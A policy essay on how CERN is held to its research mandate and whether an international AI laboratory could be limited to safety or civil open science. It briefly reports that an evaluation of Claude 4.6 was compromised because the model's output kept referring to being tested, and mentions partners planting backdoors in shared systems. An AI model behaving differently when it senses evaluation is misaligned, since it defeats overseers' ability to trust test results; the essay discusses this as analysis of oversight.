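# Limiting What an International AI Research Body May Work On: How Research Mandates Are Defined and Enforced

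## How CERN is kept to particle physics, and what a research limit consists of

Governments that set up a research institution together sometimes impose a scope restriction, a rule that limits the institution to some categories of research or bars it from others. The best-known example is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states founded it for fundamental research, keep it out of military work and require it to make its results public. It has operated under those terms since 1954.

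Politicians and researchers who want states to pool their efforts in artificial intelligence often call for a "CERN for AI", a label that covers many different proposals for a jointly funded international laboratory. In December 2026 seven European states announced a joint non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Whether governments could confine an international AI laboratory as they have confined CERN depends on what keeps CERN to particle physics. The wording of its founding treaty provides part of the constraint, and much of the rest comes from budgets, rivalry between member states and the nature of particle accelerators.

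### What Article II allows

An international organisation's mandate is the set of purposes and activities that its founding treaty allows. CERN's mandate is in Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), and four phrases in the opening paragraph matter most.

CERN exists for collaboration in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". In 1953, when its Convention was signed, "nuclear research" could mean anything from studying the structure of the proton to designing a power station. The limit therefore comes mostly from the words "pure" and "fundamental", which exclude work aimed at a reactor or some other product. The Convention defines neither word, so in practice the Council, which represents the member states, judges doubtful cases.

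The paragraph allows both pure research and research "essentially related thereto". The second phrase lets CERN develop the magnets, detectors and computers that physicists need to run collision experiments. It is also the loosest phrase in the article. Much of what CERN has done outside particle physics began as a tool for particle physics.

Under its military clause, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". This restricts the purpose of CERN's work but does not guarantee that armies will never find a use for the results, and American officials of the period assumed that they would. The historian John Krige, in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), quotes the director of the US National Science Foundation telling a commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft all rested on open research done abroad. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil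 Clauses* (2025) discusses CERN's clause alongside a similar declaration by the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow.

Finally, the results of CERN's experimental and theoretical work must be "published or otherwise made generally available". This gives every member state the same access to the results and makes it harder to run a hidden programme.

The next paragraph of Article II narrows the field. CERN may build and operate laboratories for research on high-energy particles, and it may organise international cooperation in nuclear research, for example through theoretical work, exchanges of scientists and training. The original text, in the UK Foreign Office's printing of the *Convention* (1960), even specified the equipment. It called for one laboratory with two machines, a proton synchrotron for energies above 10 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and a smaller synchro-cyclotron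 of about 0.6 GeV. Both machines accelerate protons and drive them into a target so that physicists can study what comes out. The electronvolt is the unit they use for a particle's energy. The basic programme did not include a reactor, although the words "nuclear research" alone might suggest one.

That list became too restrictive once physicists wanted a 300 GeV accelerator. The explanatory memorandum in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation des Amendements* (1969) explains why it was changed. Unstable ground and the size of the site, some 20 square kilometres, ruled out building the new machine beside the old one, and the treaty provided for only one laboratory. The Council preferred amending the treaty to founding a second organisation, and recommended a new text in December 1967. Every member state then had to accept the text in writing, and it did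 not come into force until January 1971, so approval took about three years even though the new machine was for the same kind of work.

The amendment allows several laboratories, each with at least one accelerator, and replaces the fixed pair of machines with a list of programmes that the Council can extend. It did not change the wording of the opening paragraph. The newer text is stricter about adding programmes. The 1953 version let the Council add a "supplementary programme" by a two-thirds vote, subject only to the general words of the opening paragraph. Since 1971, a new programme must also fit the narrower description of an accelerator laboratory or scientific cooperation.

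### Why accelerators and no reactor

The restriction to accelerators predates the Convention and was originally meant to make cooperation possible. The fullest insider account is *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961). Lew Kowarski was a nuclear physicist who advised one of the French diplomats behind the plan and later directed one of the planning groups.

After the war, physicists and statesmen were both looking for a joint European project. The physicists wanted machines that no single European country would pay for, while the statesmen wanted a visible product of European unity. The two groups met publicly at a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949, where Raoul Dautry, the administrator of the French atomic energy commission, read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie for an international research institution. De Broglie's message did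 not mention nuclear physics, but the conference's resolution did, and it stressed the field's peaceful uses.

Kowarski saw that atomic energy made the public willing to spend money but also brought secrecy and national separatism. The solution was to choose a subject close to uranium fission but separate from it, so that the joint laboratory's successes would still bring some benefit to the national programmes. High-energy physics was the obvious candidate, and the scientists involved had recognised this by June 1950.

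That same month UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, held its general conference in Florence. The American physicist Isidor Rabi obtained a resolution there that authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields too large for any one country. The resolution did not specify a field, and Kowarski remembered that Rabi's statement did not either, although Krige found that the press release for the initiative mentioned accelerators. Many Europeans took Rabi to mean a laboratory with an accelerator and a reactor, because his model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which was about to have both.

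Rabi opposed building a reactor at the common laboratory because he thought it would wreck the project, with each government putting its national interest, and its private atomic dealings with Washington, ahead of the laboratory. A reactor was also a legal obstacle, since Rabi wanted West Germany to join and Allied Control Law 25 of April 1946 forbade applied nuclear physics and reactor construction in occupied Germany. The French promoted a reactor anyway, and Krige argues in *CERN's early history revisited* that it would necessarily have kept the Germans out.

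In May 1951 a board of consultants proposed one very ambitious accelerator and one conventional machine that Europeans could start using early. In February 1952 eleven governments signed an agreement to plan the laboratory, which already referred to high-energy particles and fundamental science. That October, according to CERN's *Origins*, the provisional Council chose Geneva as the site and decided on a proton synchrotron of 25 to 30 GeV. The Convention followed in July 1953. The political mood in Geneva was unfavourable even though the reactor had been dropped, and it took a campaign of persuasion before CERN won a referendum there with over 70 per cent of the vote.

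Kowarski thought CERN's narrow focus helped. He wrote that a huge and sharply defined machine stimulates a certain type of active mind more than a worthy general cause such as the future of physics. More important for anyone who wants to copy the rule, the founders left out the parts of nuclear science that governments most wanted to keep to themselves, which let former enemies share the rest. They did not restrict CERN because particle physics was dangerous.

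### How the limit works without inspectors

The Convention provides for no inspectors, but it sends unresolved disputes between member states to the International Court of Justice. The Council can also dismiss a Director-General or expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. Day-to-day restraint comes from the ordinary process by which a project gets permission, money and equipment.

Permission comes from the Council, in which each state has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. A new programme needs two-thirds of all the member states, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Belgian memorandum gives an example from 1969. Appointing a Director-General, which requires the same majority, took nine votes in favour, although seven states were enough to hold the meeting. If the matter directly concerns a particular programme, two-thirds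 of the states taking part in that programme must also agree. The Council defines each programme when it approves it, and changing the definition takes another two-thirds vote. States choose which programmes to join, pay only for those, and generally vote only on those.

The Council also controls the budget, which it adopts each year, programme by programme, by a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Under the original Financial Protocol, the Director could not move funds between headings without the Finance Committee's authority. The Director-General may accept gifts, but not if their conditions conflict with CERN's purposes. That rule may matter more in future, since the record of the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session* (2025) includes a report on private donors' pledges towards a possible new collider.

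Since 1971 the treaty has required two committees to review the management's proposals before they reach the Council. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of leading physicists, advises on the science, and the Finance Committee examines the cost. At its *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session* (2026), in June, the CERN Council approved the draft budget for 2027 on the recommendation of both committees. It also approved the objectives and scope of a design phase for the Future Circular Collider, the next large machine CERN hopes to build. Individual experiments do not need a vote of the member states. CERN's Research Board had just approved one, and the Council was only informed of it.

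CERN's hardware also keeps it to particle physics. Its present main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets that accelerates particles and is of little use for anything else. In 1953 CERN's planners estimated that its first seven years would cost 130 million Swiss francs. *CERN and knowledge transfer for the benefit of medical applications*, a set of slides by Bordry (2019), one of CERN's directors, dates the first LHC studies to 1983, Council approval to 1994 and the first beams to 2008. A director who wanted to turn CERN to some other large line of work would have to ask the same governments for a different machine and wait for it to be built.

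The duty to publish and the large number of visiting scientists both make secret work at CERN harder. Bordry counted about 14,000 visiting scientific users in 2019, against some 2,600 staff. The ATLAS experiment alone had more than 3,000 members from about 40 countries, most of whom answer to universities at home. These scientists are the nearest thing CERN has to inspectors, since anyone running a secret project would have to recruit some of them or hide it from them.

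The one good historical test of whether these limits hold when someone wants to cross them began in 1958. That year Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified part of their work on controlled nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms to release energy. CERN's big synchrotron was two years from completion, and the laboratory's managers feared that the engineers would leave once it was running. John Adams, who led its construction, and the Director-General, Cornelis Bakker, proposed a joint study group on fusion with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states.

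*Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from the archives. In the Scientific Policy Committee, Werner Heisenberg pointed out that plasma physics, the study of the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place, would need a costly new machine. Patrick Blackett objected that this work went beyond CERN's remit of basic research and could lead to trouble over patents. The chairman, Edoardo Amaldi, answered that the study could leave out practical applications, and the committee let the plan through. Member states outside Euratom blocked it in the Council on 20 June 1958. A week later the Council adopted a weaker plan, for a group that would review the state of the field, carry out no research and admit Euratom only as an observer. The group compared notes and did not recommend a joint laboratory. In 1959 members of CERN's own leadership advised against entering a field of commercial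 and strategic importance. The plasma work inside CERN tailed off, and in 1960 the physicist who led it left for a Euratom group in Italy.

The limit held, and although the Convention supplied the argument, Hof attributes much of the force behind it to Britain. Britain led Europe in fusion and did not want to share its lead. One of its advisers, H. L. Verry, remarked privately that others might see the British effort as "sabotage" of French and Italian interests. If the strongest states had wanted CERN to do fusion, they could have used Amaldi's reading of Article II to justify it. Hof also describes a team at CERN that was studying plasmas by 1958, partly because the subject bore on accelerator design, although the Council had approved no fusion programme. A small departure from a mandate can thus begin as related research, and the voting rules apply only once it needs a budget line.

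This record contains no comparable test of the military clause. Perhaps governments have had little reason to challenge it, since they would gain little by hiding a weapons project in an open laboratory where many foreigners work.

### Where the edge gives

The phrase "essentially related" left room for CERN to develop the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it there in March 1989 as a way for physicists at many institutions to share information, and for several years, until the project became large, nobody had reason to object. Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau wanted CERN to lead the web's development, which they estimated would require some 35 posts for software developers. Wenninger (2013), in *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about*, recalls that management refused because member states were pressing it to cut staff costs and free money for the LHC. CERN's *A short history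 of the Web* says that, with approval of the LHC in sight, CERN decided that further web development was beyond its primary mission. The French computing institute INRIA took over CERN's role in 1995.

The two explanations are compatible, but the order of events suggests that money mattered more than the mandate. The mandate had not changed since 1989, but in 1994 there was a new rival claim on the budget.

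CERN handled medicine differently, by writing rules. Accelerators and particle detectors can be used in cancer therapy and scanning, but until 2017 such work depended largely on enthusiasts. In June of that year the Council approved a formal strategy, which the CERN Courier's *Strategic step for medical impact* (2018) describes. Projects should draw on technology or facilities that only CERN has, must not affect its core mission, and must find most of their funding elsewhere. A steering committee selects them. One facility, MEDICIS, uses a proton beam to produce radioisotopes for medical research, which is well outside particle physics. The Council still monitors this work closely, and the agenda of the CERN Council's *Restricted Council* for December 2025 had an item on a "minor modification" to the medical framework.

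CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) covers technology transfer in general. It gives priority to the scientific programme and rules out competition with industry. It also bars any transfer of knowledge for military applications. This goes a step further than Article II, which concerns CERN's own work, because it covers what outsiders will do with that work. The policy is less strict about openness than one might expect. Staff should not make a promising technology public until CERN has decided how to protect it, and contracts with companies include confidentiality clauses.

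The CLOUD experiment is one of the odd cases at the edge of CERN's mandate. It studies how cosmic rays affect cloud formation. Article II lists cosmic rays, but the result that the Council heard about in June 2026 concerned a new source of marine aerosols.

The latest case involves AI directly. On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that develops large AI models, for a long-term partnership on foundation models, which developers train once on a large body of data and then use for many different tasks. The partners want to build a "Large Physics Model", the first of its kind for collider physics. They will train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. It should then reconstruct real collisions from detector signals, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors, jobs that now require a chain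 of separate algorithms.

As a tool for physics, this fits Article II about as well as detector electronics do. CERN's AI strategy for 2026–2030 treats AI, like cryogenics and magnet design, as a capability that supports its science, and a separate set of CERN principles restricts any use of AI at the laboratory to non-military purposes. Deciding what may be shared outside CERN is harder. The partners hope that their approach will serve the wider scientific community. Mistral contributes its skill in training large models, which is also its business. The announcement sets no terms for how the company may use elsewhere what it learns, although a statement of intent may be too early for such terms. If the partnership finds a better way to train large models, the method would probably work on models that have nothing to do with physics, so it could be used more widely than a better magnet for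 the LHC.

### Four kinds of limit

CERN's rule is really a bundle, and another institution could adopt some parts of it without the rest.

A limit by field names the subject an institution may study, as Article II does with high-energy particles. A limit by purpose restricts what the work may be for, as the European Space Agency's peaceful-purposes clause does. A limit by method or scale rules out certain equipment, or experiments above a certain size, whatever the aim, as the Allied ban on building reactors in occupied Germany did. A limit by openness allows only work whose results the institution will release, as CERN's duty to publish does in effect.

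Some of these limits are easier to check than others. A visitor to a laboratory can see a reactor, and can usually tell a physics experiment from a genetics one. Purpose is harder to check, because the same apparatus may serve two purposes, and only its users' plans distinguish them. Openness is easy to confirm for published papers but hard for unpublished ones. These difficulties hardly matter at CERN, because the limits support one another: the field is remote from weapons, the machines suit only that field, and CERN publishes its results anyway.

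### Why AI has no such boundary

Applying any of this to AI requires a few terms. A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters. Training adjusts these settings step by step as the model works through large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. For example, 10,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at full speed, and somewhat less in practice. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes from year to year.

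Safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable, controllable or harder to misuse. Capability research is meant to make them able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply.

Limiting a body to particle physics excludes nearly all of science, but limiting it to AI research excludes very little, because AI is a set of methods that people apply to almost every subject. The same chips and largely the same training methods can produce a chatbot, a weather forecast, a model of proteins or a Large Physics Model. Converting an accelerator laboratory to another science would take years and a vote of governments, whereas operators of a computing centre can stop one training run and start a quite different one the same day, with no change visible from outside the building.

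Limiting AI research by its purpose works no better, because the work is often dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civil and military ends, or both help and harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who want to repair them and people who want to break in. Safety research and capability research also can't be told apart by the equipment they use.

The duty to publish makes secret work at CERN difficult, but in AI it could spread what the restriction was meant to contain. Downloading CERN's collision data does not give anyone a collider, whereas anyone who downloads a trained model's parameters and has enough chips to run it has the model.

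The closest thing AI has to CERN's accelerators is the scale of its largest training runs. These runs need many thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and a treaty could cap training compute, measured in FLOP. But a cap would not restrict the purpose of models trained under it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

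In the early 1950s, CERN's founders could exclude the part of nuclear science that governments guarded and still have a major field to study. It is not clear that AI research can be divided this way, because the research that states might be willing to share may be the same research that gives them an advantage.

Advocates have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some would confine an international body to AI safety research, hoping that rivals can share that work as they shared particle physics. Others stay closer to CERN's own terms and would allow any civil research whose results remain open. A third group wants the body to build frontier AI itself, arguing that a laboratory without the strongest models can neither study them properly nor give its members a say in them. A fourth would focus instead on restricting dangerous research everywhere, in companies and national institutes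 as well as in any joint laboratory.

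## The case for a body that does only AI safety research

Everyone who uses AI would gain from better ways of making it reliable, but a company that pays for the research captures only part of the benefit. Safety research is therefore partly a public good, and companies will probably do too little of it on their own. Supporters of a safety-only body want governments to fill the gap together and leave others to build ever stronger models.

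Samuel Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in *Politico* in May 2023. Later that year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described such a body in more detail, as one of four possible institutions it compared. The paper called it the AI Safety Project and set out what it would need and where it might fail.

### What the laboratory would do

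The Project's researchers would measure how reliable advanced models are and what dangerous things they can do. They would also develop training methods that reduce the danger, and deployment procedures that cover security, monitoring and accident response. They would have a large supply of compute, a staff of engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that develop them.

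Ho and colleagues modeled the Project on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. They saw no need for it to be purely intergovernmental, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expected the American and British governments to start it with AI companies, and other countries to join later, so that its results would influence developers everywhere. The Project would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own any other commercially valuable inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give more states a reason to join. That incentive is a little awkward for a safety-only laboratory, since it depends on the staff also producing inventions worth selling.

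Ho and colleagues defined the Project's job but did not prohibit it from doing other work. They assigned frontier AI development to a different institution, but thought that institution could easily take on the Project's work as well. The argument for keeping the two apart comes mostly from later writers.

One of these is Chatham House, the London policy institute, which considered a safety-focused "CERN for AI" in an essay without quite endorsing it. The essay's best argument is that a neutral laboratory with access to several companies' models could test them side by side, whereas a company can study its own models closely but sees little of its competitors'. The laboratory could also produce things that everyone needs but nobody profits from, such as benchmarks, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful bias. Researchers from countries with little compute could take part. The laboratory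 might also be ready sooner than a physics machine like CERN's, because its operators can add chips and servers in stages.

In the essay, Chatham House is sceptical about how much of the problem a laboratory can address, because safety depends partly on values and social effects, and some harms appear only when people use a system in a particular way. It therefore treats the laboratory as an addition to regulation.

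### Why rivals might accept the limit

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the episode to show why a leading power might help its rival. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and sharing the designs made the Soviet arsenal safer without making it more powerful. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

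Supporters of a safety-only body hope that rivals can collaborate on much of AI safety research even while they compete. If someone uses an AI model to help attack a hospital's computers, the damage is much the same wherever the model was developed, so each government has an interest in the precautions that foreign developers take. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

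To develop frontier AI jointly, each participant would have to share its best training methods, the source of its lead, with rivals working in the same laboratory. Members of a safety-only body could choose research subjects that reveal less. CERN's founders made a similar choice when they left out reactors and kept accelerators.

A body that does only safety research might also avoid worsening a race between states. A joint laboratory with its own frontier model would be a new competitor, and countries outside it might speed up in response. A laboratory that trains no such model gives them less reason to. Ho and colleagues did not expect a safety-only body to slow a race down, however. In their summary table, they list safety research as something that may help make AI development safe, but not as a way of managing geopolitical risk.

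Some cooperation between rivals already exists. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. The American and Chinese governments have cooperated far less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

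Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, is often associated with the idea of a CERN for AI, and his version would go beyond safety research. At Davos in January 2026, he said that he sometimes talked about an "international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best researchers would work with philosophers, economists and social scientists on the final steps towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). A safety-only mandate would forbid a laboratory like this, which would build AGI, however carefully. In comments that Fortune (2026) published in April, he asked for more international coordination "around safety topics" and admitted that geopolitics made it very hard.

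Hassabis's detailed plan, published in July, does not include a laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. It would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises the problem that China has no clear reason to heed an American body. Neither this body nor the laboratory Hassabis has also backed, which would have a wider mandate, is the same as the AI Safety Project.

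### Which safety research rivals could share

The comparison with permissive action links works only for research that helps a rival be careful without helping it get ahead, and safety research varies widely in this. Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to sort it, considering four dangers for a state that works with a rival. The joint work might advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival more than the state itself, or expose other national secrets. For example, a study of AI-assisted attacks on a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The fourth danger is that a hostile partner could use the project to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

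They then assessed four areas of research against these dangers.

| Area | Examples | Main worries | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Common definitions of an AI incident; standards for protecting model parameters | States steer the standards to suit themselves | Lower |
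| Infrastructure | Shared compute; common testing software | Partners turn it to capability research or tamper with it | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Test methods improve a rival's models; joint tests expose the models themselves | Higher |

Verification suits joint research because it mostly confirms what one side has already declared. For example, a verifier given a model and a set of data checks whether the developer trained the model on that data, which is less intrusive than finding out from scratch what the developer used. The parties can also limit in advance what a verifier sees. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, the partners could develop their verification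 tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols pose even less of a security risk, since the participants only write down what they all know. The main risk is political, because governments and companies have long used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Although a test only measures a model, research on evaluations can help developers make models more capable. To find the worst that a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its full ability, and product developers can use those techniques too. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk, so rivals could begin with those.

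This ranking poses a problem for the AI Safety Project because its main attractions, a large shared computing centre and a staff who test advanced models, fall under infrastructure and evaluations. The work that rivals could share most easily needs a much smaller laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues still discuss an international computing cluster as a possible joint project, and they do not conclude that states should avoid the harder areas. The cluster's designers could build in methods for verifying how members use the chips, which would both reassure members and test the methods. Sharing the cluster would also make it harder for one member to use it secretly for its own project.

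Their judgements rest on reasoning about each area, with examples, rather than on results from joint projects. They also left the benefits of cooperation out of the comparison, so the ranking shows which research is safest to share, which may not be the research that would do most to prevent an accident. Training methods that make a model behave as intended are central to Ho and colleagues' Project but are not among the four areas. One such method, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour, appears in the paper as an example of safety work that also improves performance.

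### What a written agenda looks like

A safety-only mandate would need to describe what counts as safety research, and the Singapore Consensus is a plausible draft. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference on 26 April 2025. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

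Song and colleagues confine the agenda to technical work on general-purpose AI and leave out policy research. They list three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a system's harms could be, and includes secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it. Development covers methods for specifying what a trustworthy system should do, designing it to meet that specification and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

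*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It has contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It keeps the three research areas from 2025 and adds societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that nobody prevented. Resilience had been a minor topic within the control area in 2025, but a year of growing incidents persuaded Bengio and colleagues to give it its own section.

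They also describe safety research as "often" an area of mutual interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. That exception is large for a body that needs to look inside companies' models.

The agenda shows that American and Chinese researchers can agree on a list of research topics, although their agreement committed no government or company to anything. A safety laboratory's list would also need frequent revision. The Singapore list changed noticeably in about a year, whereas CERN's members needed about three years to amend their treaty for a larger accelerator. The laboratory's founding treaty would therefore have to state its purpose in general terms and let a council keep the list up to date.

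The general terms would then matter a great deal. Both versions describe the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" allows research that does both, and the 2026 priorities include AI tools that find and repair flaws in software, which are plainly dual-use. How often safety work raises capabilities is disputed, but a lawyer could easily stretch this mandate.

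### Depending on companies for models and people

A laboratory that is not allowed to build frontier models has to study models built by others. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, named this dependence as one of the Project's two main weaknesses. Outside researchers with access to a model might copy its parameters, train another model on its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. There are therefore both commercial and security reasons for companies to refuse access. Chatham House adds that the public laboratory will learn of companies' findings late if it has to wait for them to be published.

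The other weakness is staffing. Safety researchers who leave a company for the Project no longer work alongside the people who design and train the models, so they may understand new systems less well. The company also loses their influence. If the public laboratory is always behind, ambitious researchers may not want to work there.

Ho and colleagues reply that different kinds of research need different degrees of access. Testers who look for dangerous abilities, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving, can often use the same remote connection as paying customers. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, requires the model's parameters but may not require the newest model. This reply has become stronger since 2023. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending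 on the ability. A safety laboratory with enough chips could study those models without a company's permission.

Older models are a poor substitute where the danger is new, and remote testing also has limits. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. The model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Researchers who can only query a finished model will keep running into this problem, and deeper access is what companies are most reluctant to give.

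Ho and colleagues suggest that safety researchers could hold posts at a company and at the Project at the same time. They also expect the Project's standing to attract people who do not yet work on safety. Both ideas seem reasonable, though a researcher paid by a company has a conflict of interest when judging its models.

Governments have already tried a smaller version of this arrangement. The American and British AI safety institutes, public bodies that train no frontier models, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, was testing models from Google DeepMind and several other companies under voluntary agreements. So a public body can get access to companies' models without building its own. But the institute had also just entered a research partnership with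 Google DeepMind, and Fortune asked whether it could still judge its partner's models objectively. William Isaac, a director at the company, did not directly address objectivity, but said the partnership was separate from other dealings with the institute, concerned future questions and would publish its results.

Events in the United States in 2026 showed how a government with more leverage can get access to models. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. According to Axios, OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

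The objection is therefore too strong if it means that only a developer can examine frontier models. But the British institute relied on companies' consent, and the American government relied on its powers over companies in its own territory. An international laboratory would have no such powers unless its members lent them. Hassabis's plan suggests one way members could do this. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the tests before selling in the United States. A month is enough to run a set of tests but short for research into why a model behaves as it does, so a safety laboratory would want longer and deeper access. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments would have to require their own companies to provide it.

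## The case for a body limited to civil and open science

A safety-only laboratory would have to judge whether each project makes AI safer or mainly more powerful. Supporters of a civil and open body would drop that question. Their laboratory would face no limit on how capable it could make AI, but it would do no military work, keep no results secret and sell no products.

### Why draw the line at purpose and openness

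To apply this rule, the laboratory's council would mostly need to know who wants a project, who is paying for it and whether the results will be published. An administrator can learn much of that from contracts, budgets and publication records without understanding the science. Someone who hides a military purpose may still get past these checks. But a defence ministry's funding usually shows up in the accounts, whereas two experts can disagree in good faith about whether a training method counts as safety work.

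A wider mandate should also make the body easier to fund and staff. Governments want new medicines, better forecasts and stronger industries from AI, and all of these depend on more capable systems. Researchers could work on the central problems of their field without having to show that each result improves safety. They could also supply openly published methods, which companies will probably underfund because such methods are a public good, much like safety research.

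Openness would also help to enforce the ban on military work, as it does at CERN. But AI research is much easier to apply to weapons than particle physics is, so an AI body would have to rely more on openness than CERN does.

The military ban would apply only to the laboratory. If the laboratory published a method that halved the cost of training a model, any army could use it. Supporters can reply that no member's army would get the method first, and that states have less reason to race for something they will all receive. That is a fair answer to the worry that one state will pull ahead, but it doesn't address the concern that AI is already advancing too fast everywhere.

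European researchers have argued for a shared AI laboratory since 2018, when CAIRNE, a confederation of AI laboratories then called CLAIRE, began its campaign. It wanted to reproduce the features that had attracted physicists to CERN. A central facility would have computing equipment that no single university could afford, and would be linked to a network of existing centres. Instead of joining a large permanent staff, scientists would visit for limited periods and take what they had learned back to their own institutions. An AI laboratory run this way would also get some of the supervision that visitors provide at CERN. That benefit would largely disappear if most outsiders used the machines remotely, as they easily could in AI.

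### A public instrument for scientists

The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos made a more specific proposal that September in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move, and mathematicians were arguing about how the company had obtained and released it.

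Koukoulopoulos wants publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would get free basic access, in conversation with a model or through agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Anyone who needed more, such as many agents working together or a very large amount of compute, would apply for it, as physicists apply for time on an accelerator.

Two of Koukoulopoulos's four reasons concern confidentiality. Some research uses sensitive or proprietary data, and a scientist needs to know who is accountable if it leaks. Unpublished ideas are also sensitive, because a mathematician who gives half a proof to a company's model has to trust the company not to let a later system finish it. Koukoulopoulos says the mere possibility of such reuse can destroy that trust, and cites the disputes over Navier–Stokes and over a recent result in group theory.

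His third reason is that companies compete to produce spectacular results quickly, while science also needs checking, proper credit and people who understand what a proof means. He gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to a record on gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He doesn't think anyone should have held the stronger result back, but he worries that young researchers will no longer be able to make a career if organisations with far greater resources can overtake years of their work almost at once. A public system would not have protected Stadlmann's record, and might have helped somebody else break it sooner, but it would have given her comparable tools while she worked.

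Finally, he objects to unequal access. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than the best one it sells. Scientists outside the company and its circle of collaborators could not have used that model at any price. Of his four objections, this one would be the hardest for a public laboratory to address. A secure computing centre running models that anyone can download would address the concern about confidentiality and partly address the one about different incentives. Closing the gap in access would require models about as good as the ones companies keep to themselves.

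In this plan, "open" means that scientists throughout academia could use the systems while keeping their work in progress private. This privacy is compatible with a duty to publish. Observatories often let astronomers keep new data to themselves for a fixed period before releasing it to everyone, and an AI laboratory could treat its users' work the same way. However, Koukoulopoulos's list of data that needs protection includes classified data, most of which a strictly civil and open body would have to turn away.

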